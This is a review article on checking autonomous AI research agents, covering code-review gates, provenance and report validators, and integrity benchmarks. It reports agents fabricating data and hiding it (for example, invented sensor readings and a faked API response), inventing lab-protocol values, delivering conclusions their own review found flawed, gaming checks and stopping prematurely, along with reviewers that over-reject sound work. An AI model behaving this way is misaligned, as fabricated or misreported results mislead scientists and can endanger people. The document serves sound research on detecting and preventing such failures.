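| Designed to be invisible to the gate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 65 | 18 | 46 | 1 |

The gate depended heavily on the quality of the tests. It stopped all four wrong results that came with a good test, but none of the 15 that came with a poor one. Those errors included shifted bin edges and a mix-up between degrees and radians. Since the coder normally writes both the tool and its tests, it can easily overlook the same problem in both.

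The reviewer stopped 46 of the 47 defects that passed the gate, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls. Rejecting submissions at random at that rate would have stopped only about 27 of the 47 defects. A language model compared the reviewer's stated reasons with the planted defects and judged that the reviewer had named the defect in 44 of the 46 cases.

The reviewer rejected the 40 controls mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Many of these objections identified real weaknesses, but the rejections count as false because the controls had no planted defect.

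With the review switched off, 46 of the 65 defects were accepted. None were accepted when either the gate's scan of text and code or its tests were switched off, because the reviewer caught everything the gate would have stopped. The reviewer also caught the one defect it had accepted before. Neither of those gate checks was therefore necessary for detection in this benchmark, but they can reject a faulty submission before it reaches the reviewer.

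### Choosing a reviewer

Zhou also compared eight models from five providers as the reviewer. Each model detected 31 to 46 of the 47 defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the 69 controls. Three GPT models detected the most defects and also rejected the most controls. Their verdicts sometimes changed when they reviewed the same package again.

The default reviewer, gpt-5.6-sol, was at the strict end on both measures. A strict reviewer is a reasonable choice if a defective tool could affect many later results. But each false rejection uses up a submission and requires another review, and too many can leave the pipeline without a tool it needs.

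The planted-defect benchmark cost US$259 in model calls. To estimate the cost of normal use, Zhou had four models write the same tool from the same brief in 25 trials. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the coder, the pipeline accepted a tool in seven of ten trials, at a median cost of US$82 per trial. The other three ran out of submissions with a reviewer objection still unresolved. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, the pipeline accepted a tool in all five trials, at a median cost of US$6.50.

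Claude's own work made up a median of 89% of the cost of its trials. DeepSeek's own work cost only about 70 cents per trial, so most of the cost of its trials came from the lead and the reviewer. The two aren't fully comparable, because DeepSeek changed less of the existing toolkit, which may have made its tools easier to approve.

### How many accepted tools would be defective

How far to trust an accepted tool depends on the share of submissions that are defective, as well as on the detection rate. Suppose the coder submits 1,000 tools, of which 200 are defective, and the checks perform as they did in the benchmark.

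| | Gate alone | Gate and review |
|---|---|---|
| Defective tools accepted | 200 × 47/65 ≈ 145 | 200 × 1/65 ≈ 3 |
| Sound tools accepted | 800 × 69/69 = 800 | 800 × 29/69 ≈ 336 |
| Defective share of accepted tools | 145/945 ≈ 15.3% | 3/339 ≈ 0.9% |

The review reduces the defective share from about one in seven to one in 110, at the price of rejecting 464 sound tools.

This calculation assumes that real defects are as easy to catch as planted ones and that every sound tool resembles the controls. The 0.9% is also uncertain because it rests on a single missed defect. One miss in 65 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, which would raise the defective share to 4.7%.

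The calculation also assumes only one submission per tool. If the coder could submit the same unchanged tool five times and the reviewer's verdicts were independent, a defective tool that passes the gate would have about a 10% chance of acceptance, up from 2%, and the defective share would rise to 1.9%. About 93% of the sound tools would also get through. Real resubmissions should have better results, since the coder normally tries to fix the problem, but repeated attempts still give a defect more chances to get through.

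The share of submissions that are defective before checking matters most, because strict checks can't fully make up for a coder that rarely writes a correct tool. If 215 of every 222 submissions were defective, as in the test of Claude Haiku 4.5, about 53% of the tools that passed both checks would still be defective.

### Planted and natural defects

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones. A planted defect is usually a single clear change to working code, whereas a coder who misunderstands the science can write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. Eleven of the 65 defects came from objections that the code reviewer had raised during real analyses. These are realistic, but a reviewer had already caught errors like them, and mistakes that every reviewer missed couldn't enter the benchmark this way.

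The reviewer's verdicts also varied between runs. It accepted one defective package in the main run but rejected the identical package in two others, so the score of 46 out of 47 could easily have been slightly different. A laboratory could run several reviews and reject a tool that fails any of them, but with a strict reviewer this would cause even more false rejections.

### CrossAudit and the value of a different provider

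*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) also uses a model from another provider to review each new piece of an agent's research. Ordinary scripts first check matters such as units and missing records. The reviewer then audits the work against rules written by a person. It can block the work only by citing a rule, and it can't overrule a script. If the two models still disagree after three rounds, a person decides. Like auto_research, CrossAudit uses two repositories so that the agent doing the research can't edit the audit reports.

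A version of CrossAudit has run on a computational chemistry project, with a Claude-based research agent and an auditor from OpenAI. In 21 audits, the auditor raised 23 distinct problems, and later audits confirmed that the agent had fixed 20 of them. The project had no comparison without the auditor, so nobody knows how many of these problems would have been found anyway.

Dong and Chen also planted 43 defects in 30 artificial pieces of work. The scripts caught 17, a Claude-based auditor caught 38 and a GPT-based auditor caught 41. But the GPT-based auditor also blocked all ten pieces that had no defects, so its decision to block didn't help distinguish defective work from sound work. Much of this wrongful blocking seems to have come from a rule that every number must have a unit and a source. The GPT-based auditor applied the rule literally, including to numbers that the rule's author hadn't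 meant to cover, and Dong and Chen later planned to narrow it. The trial was not properly blind, because the list of defects had been public from the start.

A smaller test supports running scripted checks before any model review. A model auditor had to convert units to decide whether two energies agreed, and its arithmetic was off by up to 0.0018 electronvolts, about 20 times the difference it had to judge. A four-line script got the comparison right every time.

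One reason to use a different provider's model to review the code is that models tend to favour their own writing, although later studies found that much of this preference reflects real differences in quality. Another is that models from one company may share blind spots, which Dong and Chen describe as a conjecture. Models from different companies can also share mistakes, because they learn from much of the same public text.

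Neither system's tests have isolated the benefit. In the CrossAudit trial, a script generated all the work, so no auditor reviewed the output of its own model family. In the auto_research benchmark, every reviewer saw the same prepared defects, and Zhou didn't vary who had written them. In five of the tool-writing trials, the coder and reviewer were both OpenAI models. All five produced an accepted tool after an average of 2.8 rejections, the same average as for a coder from another company, Z.AI. But these trials didn't measure how many defects remained in the accepted tools. In a direct test, models from several providers would review their own code and one another's, and an independent set of answers would show which tools were wrong.

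### The human decision

A person deciding whether to promote a tool can run its analysis code without starting the agents, but reading the code takes longer. The 25 tools in the auto_research toolkit average about 330 lines of analysis code and about 445 lines of tests. Zhou hasn't yet measured how much work this human check takes. It is most likely to help with errors that take knowledge of the instrument to notice, such as missing data from one of three detectors.

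## Tracing each reported number to the output it came from

A well-tested tool helps only if the numbers in the final report come from it. Kim and Ailamaki point out that an agent can run an evaluation and still report a different figure, because nothing ties the text to the output. Software can detect this mismatch only if it has provenance, a record of the data, software, versions and settings that produced an output.

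### What a provenance record holds

The auto_research system, for example, analysed a May 2022 observation by the IXPE satellite of Cygnus X-1, a black hole with a companion star. It found that the X-rays were 3.37% polarized, with an uncertainty of 0.20 percentage points. A full record for this value would contain the following.

| Part of the record | Content for this value |
|---|---|
| Input | IXPE observation 01002901 from NASA's public archive |
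| Software | The analysis tool and the IXPE software it calls, with their versions |
| Calibration data | The database release, and the files for the period closest to the observation |
| Settings | X-ray energies of 2–8 kiloelectronvolts, weighted events, background subtracted |
| Output | 3.37% ± 0.20 |
| Content hash | A fingerprint of the output file |
| Earlier outputs | The prepared data files that the tool used |

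A content hash is a short string that a program computes from every byte of a file. Changing even one byte almost certainly changes the hash, so anyone can check whether the file has changed by recomputing it. A matching hash doesn't show that the contents are correct, and hashes may differ only because of rounding, as with the photoluminescence tool. A hash also gives little protection if an agent can alter both the file and the recorded hash. Wang and colleagues surveyed agent records and found few systems that reported making them tamper-evident.

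The links to earlier outputs let a person check that each tool received the right input. They also help when someone finds a mistake later. After someone discovered that a data routine had dropped one of IXPE's three detectors, for example, the links could identify every result that needed recalculating.

The World Wide Web Consortium published a common vocabulary for these records, called PROV, in 2013. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing such as a data file, an activity is a process such as a fit, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. Standard relations connect them. In the Cygnus X-1 example, the analysis "used" the observation file and "generated" the polarization file, so the polarization file "was derived from" the observation. A shared vocabulary makes it easier for one laboratory's software to read another's records, but each field still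 has to decide which settings matter.

### What an agent did and what supports its claim

Wang and colleagues distinguish execution provenance from evidence tracing because an output can influence a conclusion without supporting it. Execution provenance covers everything that happened in a run and how the steps relate. Evidence tracing keeps only the parts that show what supports or contradicts a claim and where the claim's content came from.

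The output cited for a number may not show how many analyses the agent ran. One agent might run a single analysis and report the result, while another runs twenty and reports the most striking one. If both cite the same output, their evidence looks identical, and a reader needs the full record to see that the second agent chose from twenty results.

Wang and colleagues call a link between an output and a claim a candidate link when software can trace content from one to the other but nobody has established that the output supports the claim. Automatic matching of numbers often produces candidate links, because it can show where a number probably came from without showing that the sentence around it is true.

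### The rule in auto_research

In auto_research, the agents that search the literature, analyse data and judge results can finish a task only by submitting a report. A report validator then checks each number. According to Zhou, it accepts a number only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The number appears in an output that the report cites, and a tool from the toolkit produced that output.
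- The number appears in the research request that the report cites.
- The report gives the number's location in a paper that it cites.

The validator also checks that each cited figure exists and that each cited output still matches its recorded hash. If the report fails, the validator returns it to the agent with the reasons.

Some sources can never support a reported number. One is the output of a shell, the command line on which an agent can run any program, because a shell command can print a number that the model made up, and code run there hasn't passed the tool gate. For similar reasons, the validator rejects numbers from files or web pages that an agent has read. Failed tool calls are excluded because they may leave partial or default values. Synthetic data is useful for testing a tool, but it is excluded because a result computed from it can look just like a measurement. Anything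 computed from a failed call's output or from synthetic data is also excluded, so an agent can't make such a number acceptable by passing it through another tool.

The rule can also exclude a correct value. In one test with weaker models, the toolkit had no working tool for one fit to the May data, so an agent did the fit in a shell. The final report listed both quantities from that fit as not measured. The agent in charge of the analysis had received the values but left them out because the fit hadn't subtracted the background, so the exclusion depended partly on that agent's judgment.

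### One polarization value from the archive to the report

The 3.37% degree of polarization reported for Cygnus X-1 comes from raw data in NASA's archive. A routine in the toolkit prepared the data and selected the calibration files closest in time to the observation. A tool that the agents wrote for this analysis then calculated the degree of polarization from the X-rays between 2 and 8 kiloelectronvolts.

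Another new tool compared the result with the published value of 4.01% ± 0.20. It divided the difference by the combined uncertainty:

(3.37 − 4.01) ÷ √(0.20² + 0.20²) ≈ −2.3

The new value is therefore about 2.3 standard deviations below the published one. When a report cites this comparison, the validator checks the output's hash and searches the output for 3.37. A person can follow the links from the comparison to the polarization calculation and then to the original observation.

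The agents were asked to report any discrepancy above three standard deviations, and all 14 quantities they compared were within that limit. But all ten values for the degree of polarization were lower than the published ones. The agents reported this offset but did not find its cause, which a related study traced to how the analysis weighted individual X-rays. Complete provenance for all ten values would not necessarily have revealed the offset, which showed up only in the comparison with published results.

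Kim and Ailamaki give a more serious example of a traceable but wrong number. A researcher interrupts an agent that is changing how a project splits its data into training and test sets. The training program now uses the new split, but the test program still uses the old one. Both programs run without errors and every accuracy figure comes from a real run, but the figures are meaningless because the model is tested on data it was trained on.

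### How a number can match by accident

The auto_research validator checks that a number appears in the cited output, but not that the agent took it from the right place. A second observation of Cygnus X-1, from June, gave a polarization of 3.73%. If a model swapped two digits and reported 3.37% for June, the validator would match it to the May value in the comparison and accept the mistake.

An invented number can also match by chance. As an illustration, suppose a model invents a percentage between 0.00 and 9.99, which gives 1,000 possible values. Suppose the cited output contains 50 numbers in the same range, and all values are equally likely and independent. The chance of at least one match is

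1 − (999/1,000)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If the report and the output give only one decimal place, there are 100 possible values, and the chance rises to

1 − (99/100)⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

These figures are not estimates of auto_research's error rate. The real chances of a coincidental match could be higher, because a model tends to invent plausible values and the output also contains plausible values, or lower if the output is short. The calculation still suggests two simple precautions, citing the smallest relevant part of an output and comparing values before rounding them.

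If a tool repeats its arguments in its output, the rule as stated may also accept a number that the model typed into the call. A validator could prevent this by accepting only the fields that the tool calculated.

Numbers from papers get a weaker check. The agent has to say where in the paper the number is, but the validator doesn't check that it's there, because text extracted from PDF files is unreliable. An agent can therefore get a number wrong, give a plausible location and still pass. Zhou found a similar problem with a claim in words. An agent cited a 1988 paper as explaining why some correlations in its analysis were greater than 1, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

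### Linking to a particular value

A stricter approach is to link each number to one specific value. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that produces a complete manuscript from a dataset. Before the model writes the results section, the software gives a unique label to every number in the available tables and outputs. The model must link each number it writes to the matching label. A program then checks that every number is linked to a valid label.

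Authors often need numbers that don't appear in an output. For example, a statistical model may return a coefficient of 0.405, while readers expect an odds ratio, which is e^0.405, or about 1.5. In data-to-paper, the language model writes the formula and a short explanation, with a link for the original coefficient. The software does the arithmetic and lists the formula in an appendix. If the language model needs a value that isn't available, it has to write "[unknown]", and the software abandons the whole manuscript.

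A reader can click on a number in the finished paper to trace it to the table, output file and lines of code that produced it. Checking a number against its linked source is much less likely to produce a chance match than searching the whole output for it. The model can still link to the wrong row or choose the wrong formula, but a reader can see which value it used.

In the version published in *NEJM AI*, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) checked ten papers that the system had written about two simple datasets, and for which it had chosen its own research questions. The tables correctly showed the results of the analysis in all ten, but two papers had major errors. One had a sound analysis but drew conclusions that went beyond it. The other used a faulty analysis to claim a link between politicians' party membership and their interactions on Twitter.

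The system did worse on harder tasks. With a more complex dataset on infections in healthcare workers, it merged files incorrectly or mishandled time periods. It failed in 90% of runs when asked to reproduce a published comparison of many prediction methods, but in only 10% to 20% when the comparison included fewer methods. In the cases tested, a few comments from a person were enough to correct the analyses.

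Most of these papers predate the clickable links, so the error rates don't show how much the links help. The models were also early versions of ChatGPT, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the two faulty papers show a limit that applies to any model, because a link from a table to its code would have worked equally well for the sound analyses and the faulty one.

### Kosmos and the accuracy of traceable statements

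Kosmos, the agent that can work for hours on one task, traces whole statements to their sources. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), each statement in its reports cites either a scientific paper or a notebook containing the code and results of an analysis.

To measure accuracy, expert scientists judged 102 statements from three reports. They had to analyse the data again, search the literature themselves or judge whether an interpretation was reasonable, without using the cited papers or notebooks as evidence. The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements.

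| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Count that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Statements that interpreted results were the least accurate, even though the scientists judging them assumed that the underlying findings were correct. There were only about 19 such statements, so the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistical significance as scientific importance.

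The scientists could count a statement as supported if their own analysis confirmed its central idea, even when the figures differed somewhat. The 85.5% score for data analysis therefore doesn't mean that 85.5% of the numbers were exactly right.

One rejected statement described a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. When a scientist repeated the analysis, the correlation was weak and not significant, apparently because Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the animals. Kosmos also interpreted a small change in the fats of cooled mice as an adaptation to cold. The average proportion was 0.310 in cooled mice and 0.300 in mice kept warm, but untreated mice were in between, at 0.306. The scientist who reviewed the statement didn't think such a small difference supported the explanation.

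A typical Kosmos account of one discovery contains about 25 claims. At the measured accuracy, about five of them would be wrong, and a reader couldn't tell which ones by checking whether they have a citation. The links save time by leading directly to the relevant notebook or paper, but someone still has to read it.

### Checking runs, numbers and conclusions

Systems that promise evidence for an agent's claims can check very different things. The simplest check is whether a run happened at all. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system that confirms, before any code runs, that the task has properly formed success criteria. After the task, the system checks a separate log for the run's identifier, the required files and a status of "finished". It compares numerical results only if the criteria require this.

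EviBound would catch an agent that claimed to have run an experiment it never started. In a test of eight tasks, it verified seven and blocked one before execution, and no false claims got through. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a false-claim rate of around 30%. An agent could also complete a run and misreport a result that nobody had listed among the criteria.

According to Zhou, a related design, Liu's (2026) evidence-carrying termination, goes further by linking each number to logged tool calls. This addresses where each number came from as well as whether the run happened, but a logged call can still contain a faulty calculation.

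*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence that each type of claim needs. A citation needs a real paper whose content fits the description, a number needs a recorded output, a description of a method needs matching code, and a conclusion has to follow from other supported claims. While drafting a paper, the ScientistOne system tags each factual claim with a pointer to its evidence, such as a particular line in a log. It removes the tags from the final version, so readers don't get the clickable trail that data-to-paper provides.

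In 15 papers on computing problems, 627 of 639 numbers (98.1%) matched the log line that the system had cited. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", and two to four were real mismatches. But a number counts as a match if it is within 5% of the logged value. On one task about the cost of moving data between cloud servers, the ScientistOne solution scored 618.08 and a human expert's solution scored 626.24. These scores differ by 1.3%, so the check would still pass if they were swapped. The system separately requires its main score to match the best run.

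An audit of other research agents by Meng and colleagues shows why it matters which run a number came from. They reran the code behind 12 papers by Sakana AI's agent, AI Scientist-v2, and could confirm the reported score in only five. In four of the other seven, the paper gave a score from a different experiment. For example, one program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a variant tested later. Both scores came from real runs, so the claim would have passed a check that only looked for a completed run.

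| System | Did a run happen? | Did the number come from it? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviBound | Checks the log | Checks only if the task requires it | Not checked |
| auto_research | Requires a successful tool call, unless the number is from the request or a paper | Looks for the number in the cited output | Other agents judge |
| data-to-paper | Runs the code itself | Requires a link to a labelled value | A model reviews the text, and a person can too |
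| Kosmos | Cites a notebook or paper | Provides a link for a person to follow | A person has to judge |
| ScientistOne | Checks the recorded files | Compares the number with a cited log line | A model looks for unsupported claims |

No system in the table has a fixed rule for deciding whether a conclusion follows. ReAgent, described in *Beyond the Text* (2026), gets closer by comparing an agent-written paper's claims with its code and then rerunning experiments to collect evidence. This can reveal that the paper describes a method the code doesn't implement, but deciding whether a result justifies a broad scientific claim still takes judgment.

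Language models don't always provide that judgment reliably. One ScientistOne paper described a search guided by a language model, although the submitted code was a fixed procedure that never called one. The system's own verification missed the discrepancy. The verification also didn't fully cover exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal". An automated reviewer rejected some ScientistOne papers that used such phrases and accepted others that made more careful claims from the same data.

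## What agents report when data or tools are missing

A report validator can reject a number that has no source, but the agent still has to write something in its place. In the earlier binding example, the database has no entry for the compound, so the agent should report that it found no measured value.

### Why an unfinished task is a hard test

An agent's report that it could not obtain a value looks like a failure to the person who asked. Anyone who judges by appearance will prefer a report with an invented value, such as 42 nanomolar, because it looks like a success.

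Automatic scoring can have the same bias. If a benchmark gives a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, a wrong guess scores the same as a blank answer. To find out what agents do when data or tools are missing, a test has to include tasks where stopping is the right answer, and give credit for stopping.

### How often agents misreport

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) contains 33 research scenarios written for this purpose, three in each of 11 categories. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted all of them, making 231 runs. Each model worked in a simple loop, with tools for running code, handling files and writing a report. Yang and colleagues labelled the runs by hand, using checklists written beforehand.

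They found misconduct in 36 runs, or 15.6%. Another 43 runs involved no misconduct but had other problems, such as poor methods or incomplete work. The overall problem rate of 34.2% includes both groups, so it is not a fabrication rate.

| Category | Misconduct | Any problem |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule about which tools or methods to use | 7 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Inventing missing data | 7 of 21 | 17 of 21 |
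| Inventing missing steps in a procedure | 5 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 4 of 21 | 11 of 21 |
| Tuning a model on its test data | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| Reporting only the favourable measures | 0 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

The models did well on familiar rules of data science but badly when they lacked something they needed. One task required a particular Anthropic model to analyse interviews, but the agent had no access key. Qwen3.5 wrote a response itself, saved it as if it had come from Anthropic and reported the themes in it. Another task was to turn incomplete laboratory notes into instructions for making copper nanoparticles, where a wrong value could injure someone. Kimi supplied a centrifuge speed and a solvent that weren't in the notes and credited them to the literature.

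An agent can finish some of the scenarios honestly, although Yang and colleagues describe stopping as the only correct response in all of them. In one, the agent has to say whether a company should launch a new recommendation system after mixed test results, and it can pass by weighing the bad results along with the good. Such scenarios may partly explain the zeros in the table.

Each category had only three scenarios, so small differences between models mean little, but the range was wide, from one case of misconduct for Claude to 12 for Kimi. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how well they agreed with one another on the labels, and newer models may behave differently. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* separately tested 18 model variants and found that they failed about one in three integrity decisions under the strongest pressure. Larger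 models and better reasoning didn't reliably solve the problem.

### Disclosed and undisclosed synthetic data

The missing-data category has three scenarios. In one, a file of machine sensor readings has column headings but no rows. In another, a set of ocean measurements is missing many temperature and salinity values. In the third, the task is an annual forecast of electricity demand, but the usable data cover only a week.

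In one run with the empty sensor file, Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average vibration of 3.50 millimetres per second, named four machines that weren't in the file and recommended a maintenance schedule for them. Nothing in the report showed that Claude had invented the readings.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the prompt caused this behaviour. Each model attempted each scenario three times with the original prompt and three times with a shorter one, for 63 runs per prompt.

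| Outcome | Original prompt | Shorter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, disclosed | 23 of 63 (36.5%) | 33 of 63 (52.4%) |
| Synthetic data, undisclosed | 13 of 63 (20.6%) | 2 of 63 (3.2%) |
| All synthetic data | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 35 of 63 (55.6%) |

The shorter prompt made the agents disclose synthetic data much more often but hardly changed how often they produced it. Three of the 33 disclosures were only partial, and counting those as undisclosed would raise the 3.2% figure to 7.9%.

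The averages also obscure a large difference between scenarios. With the original prompt, six of the seven models produced synthetic data in every run of the sensor and ocean scenarios, but in no run of the electricity scenario, where a week of real data allowed some analysis. The seventh, GPT-5.2, produced none in any of these repeated runs, although the paper's abstract attributes the behaviour to all seven models.

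### What changed in the prompt

The original prompt stated that no human was available to help, listed "Stopping or giving up due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty" among the forbidden actions, and required the agent to make a tool call in every response until the report was finished. For the shorter prompt, Yang and colleagues deleted these instructions and left the task unchanged.

They didn't add any encouragement to stop. The shorter prompt still required a full report with figures. The agent framework included a command for quitting an unsolvable task, but the command's description labeled this a "project failure". Zhou later summarized the second condition as one in which agents could report a failure. This could suggest that the new prompt gave them permission, although it only removed a prohibition.

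Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining synthetic data to an internal preference for completing tasks, which they think training encourages by rewarding models for continuing. That is plausible, but the demand for a finished report may also have contributed. Testing a third prompt, in which "not enough data" was an acceptable result, would help separate the two explanations.

### What a guardrail has to stop

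Removing pressure from a prompt takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, since a reader can discard synthetic data that the report discloses. But with the original prompt, all six models that invented readings for the empty sensor file disclosed them in some runs but not in others, even at temperature zero. Agents also often mentioned a problem in a limitations section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged.

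Preventing the substitution itself requires a rule about what counts as a result. For the sensor file, ordinary software could count the rows before the analysis and mark the task as blocked if there are none, as CyberNeuro does when an input is missing. If only some of the data are missing, the rule needs a minimum amount, which someone who knows the field has to set. The electricity file contains one week of readings taken every 15 minutes, which is 672 of the 35,040 values in a year, or about 1.9%. A rule could block an annual forecast from so little data and still allow a description of that week.

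A rule can also be applied at the end, as when the auto_research validator rejects numbers computed from synthetic data. Agents sometimes satisfy a check without doing the work it was meant to confirm, so they should not be able to change the software that applies these rules.

### Declared failure in auto_research

A harness that blocks invented values also has to give the agent an acceptable way to finish without them. In auto_research, an agent can retry after an error it might be able to correct, but only a fixed number of times. If the task still can't be done, the agent reports this to the scientist or ends the run in a failed state. The prompts tell agents that declaring a failure carries no penalty. Zhou based this choice on the results of SciIntegrity-Bench.

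One analysis called for 47 satellite observations, but two were still encrypted because other scientists had exclusive rights to them. Both were among the long observations that the analysis was expected to rely on most. The agents asked the scientist whether to continue with the other 45, and the final report listed the two as not measured. It also stated that a requested table was missing because the tool for making it had failed code review.

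A missing tool caused similar gaps when Zhou ran the Cygnus X-1 analysis six times, three with the default models and three with weaker models in the main roles. Each run was supposed to measure 14 quantities.

| Models | Run | Quantities reported | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Default | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Default | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Weaker | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Weaker | 5 | 12 | 2 |
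| Weaker | 6 | 12 | 2 |

In run 1, the code reviewer rejected all five versions of a new tool, so the agents reported only what the existing tools could measure. In run 5, mentioned earlier, the lead analyst left out two values that an agent had calculated in a shell. The agent judging the results had told the team to record those quantities as not measured if no approved tool could produce them. Because the lead left the values out, the run didn't test whether the validator would have caught them.

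### Why the two sets of results aren't a controlled comparison

Zhou contrasts these reports with the results from SciIntegrity-Bench, where models produced synthetic data in 55.6% of runs without the added pressure. The contrast is encouraging, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | SciIntegrity-Bench, missing data | auto_research, Cygnus X-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What was missing | Some or all of the data | Tools for some measurements |
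| Agents | One model with basic tools | Several models with separate roles |
| Instructions about stopping | Forbidden, or no longer forbidden | No penalty for a declared failure |
| Check on reported numbers | None | Report validator |
| Runs | 126 | 6 |

Any of these differences could have affected the outcome. The Cygnus X-1 agents had real observations and published values for comparison, so they had less reason to invent data than an agent with an empty file. Zhou also didn't run the system without the validator or without the promise of no penalty, so the results don't show which of them helped. A fair test would give the same models the same incomplete tasks and turn each safeguard on and off.

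### Flaws that agents notice and leave in place

Even when the data exist, agents often report a conclusion that they have reason to doubt. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 tasks based on published papers to eight combinations of model and harness. They collected 800 trajectories, which are complete records of each run, including the code, data and final report. Each agent had to review its own report before finishing.

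The most common of the 45 kinds of failure was "uncorrected self-awareness", which occurred in 660 of the 800 trajectories (82.5%). Fei and colleagues define it as identifying severe flaws during review but failing to fix them before delivery. An agent can meet this definition while openly describing the flaw, so the figure doesn't measure concealment or fabrication.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 simulated the preference for one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, compared with exactly zero in a control. When it reviewed its own work, it noted that the control would have given zero whatever the chemistry, and that individual energies varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole. It did not change its conclusion, and the benchmark's automatic scoring gave the run full marks.

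The 82.5% is probably less precise than it looks. Another AI agent assigned the labels, and its agreement with human experts on 50 trajectories was 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Fei and colleagues consider labels that depend on an agent's reasoning, as this one does, less reliable than the rest. The labeling agent was also under a kind of completion pressure, because a checking program normally rejected its analysis if it listed fewer than 28 issues, and each new attempt had to list at least five more than the last. This may have led it to count some minor flaws as severe.

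Invented results were much rarer, at 125 of 800 trajectories (15.6%), and varied more between models. They appeared in 3 of 100 trajectories each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. In one case, MiniMax-M3 was combining results from several weight-gain trials and couldn't read one paper's tables because they were images. It assumed a baseline, filled in the missing averages and reported effect sizes with p-values. It labelled this step a reconstruction in the code, but its main conclusion still depended on it.

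Better models may therefore invent fewer results but still deliver conclusions that they themselves have found flawed. Fei and colleagues suggest that when an agent's own review calls a result uninterpretable, the harness could reject the report until the agent changes the result or the claim. They haven't tested this. Agents might get their reports accepted by writing milder reviews, so a separate reviewer may be needed.

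### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that reported failure on every task would never invent a result, but it would be useless. Run 1 of the Cygnus X-1 analysis had a milder form of this problem. It left six quantities unmeasured, although two other runs with the same models built the necessary tools and measured everything. Allowing more retries might have helped.

Some agents give up with far less reason. Fei and colleagues found that 129 of the 800 trajectories (16.1%) ended prematurely, though limits on time and computing may have contributed. In one run, Qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, reported that it was ready for further instructions and stopped after about 65 seconds without running any code.

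SciIntegrity-Bench isn't designed to measure this cost, and an agent that quit immediately in every scenario would get a nearly perfect score. A better test pairs each impossible task with a possible version, such as the same sensor file with and without its readings. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses a paired design to measure whether tool-using agents stop too often or too rarely. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) compares success on feasible tasks with detection of infeasible ones, and no model was best at both. Agents also used far less computation when they recognised an impossible task early than when they failed after a long attempt.

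How much unnecessary stopping matters depends on how common impossible tasks are. Suppose a laboratory gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible, and the agent stops on 90% of the impossible tasks and 10% of the others:

Correct stops: 50 × 0.90 = 45

Unnecessary stops: 950 × 0.10 = 95

About two-thirds of the agent's declared failures would be unnecessary, even though it recognised nearly all the impossible tasks. Compared with an agent that never stops, it would avoid 45 unsupported results but stop unnecessarily 95 times, or about twice for each unsupported result avoided. The extra stops are worthwhile if an unsupported result would mislead later work, but not if a scientist would spot it immediately. Withholding finished results because of their estimated risk involves the same kind of choice.

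In many tasks, an agent can obtain some of the requested quantities but not others, so it is better to score each one separately. The agent should get credit for a correct value or a justified "not measured", and lose credit for inventing a value or omitting one it could have obtained. On the electricity task, for example, it could earn full marks by describing the week of real data and declining to forecast the year.

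## Deciding which results may be used

Most runs end with a result rather than a declared failure, so someone has to decide whether to use the result. A completed run is weak evidence that its result is right.

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for astrophysics, on 14 short calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the oldest light in the universe. The agent attempted each one ten times with CAMB's documentation and ten times without. Without the documentation, about 47% of attempts ran and used largely correct settings but produced the wrong curve. The documentation raised the average score from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1, but two calculations still almost always came out wrong. In one of them, most attempts left out one option, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

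Longer tasks had the same problem. In five attempts to estimate the mass of dark matter around one galaxy, the largest estimate was about 800 times the smallest, and none of the reports included a warning that the estimate was unreliable. The short calculations used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But a harness that checks only whether a program finished would accept results with such mistakes from any model.

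### How one fault reaches several results

It helps to draw a workflow as a graph, with a point for each step and an arrow from each step to every step that uses its output. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is called a directed acyclic graph.

Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026), in *Structure Before Intelligence*, use a small example with seven steps. It starts from a published table that compares software for finding genetic variants in DNA sequencing data:

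source table → rows for A → averages → report A

source table → rows for B → ranking → report B

Report A compares settings for padding, the number of extra DNA bases that the software examines on each side of a target region. Report B ranks 28 combinations of software and settings. A mistake in the averages can spoil only report A, but a mistake in the source table can spoil both.

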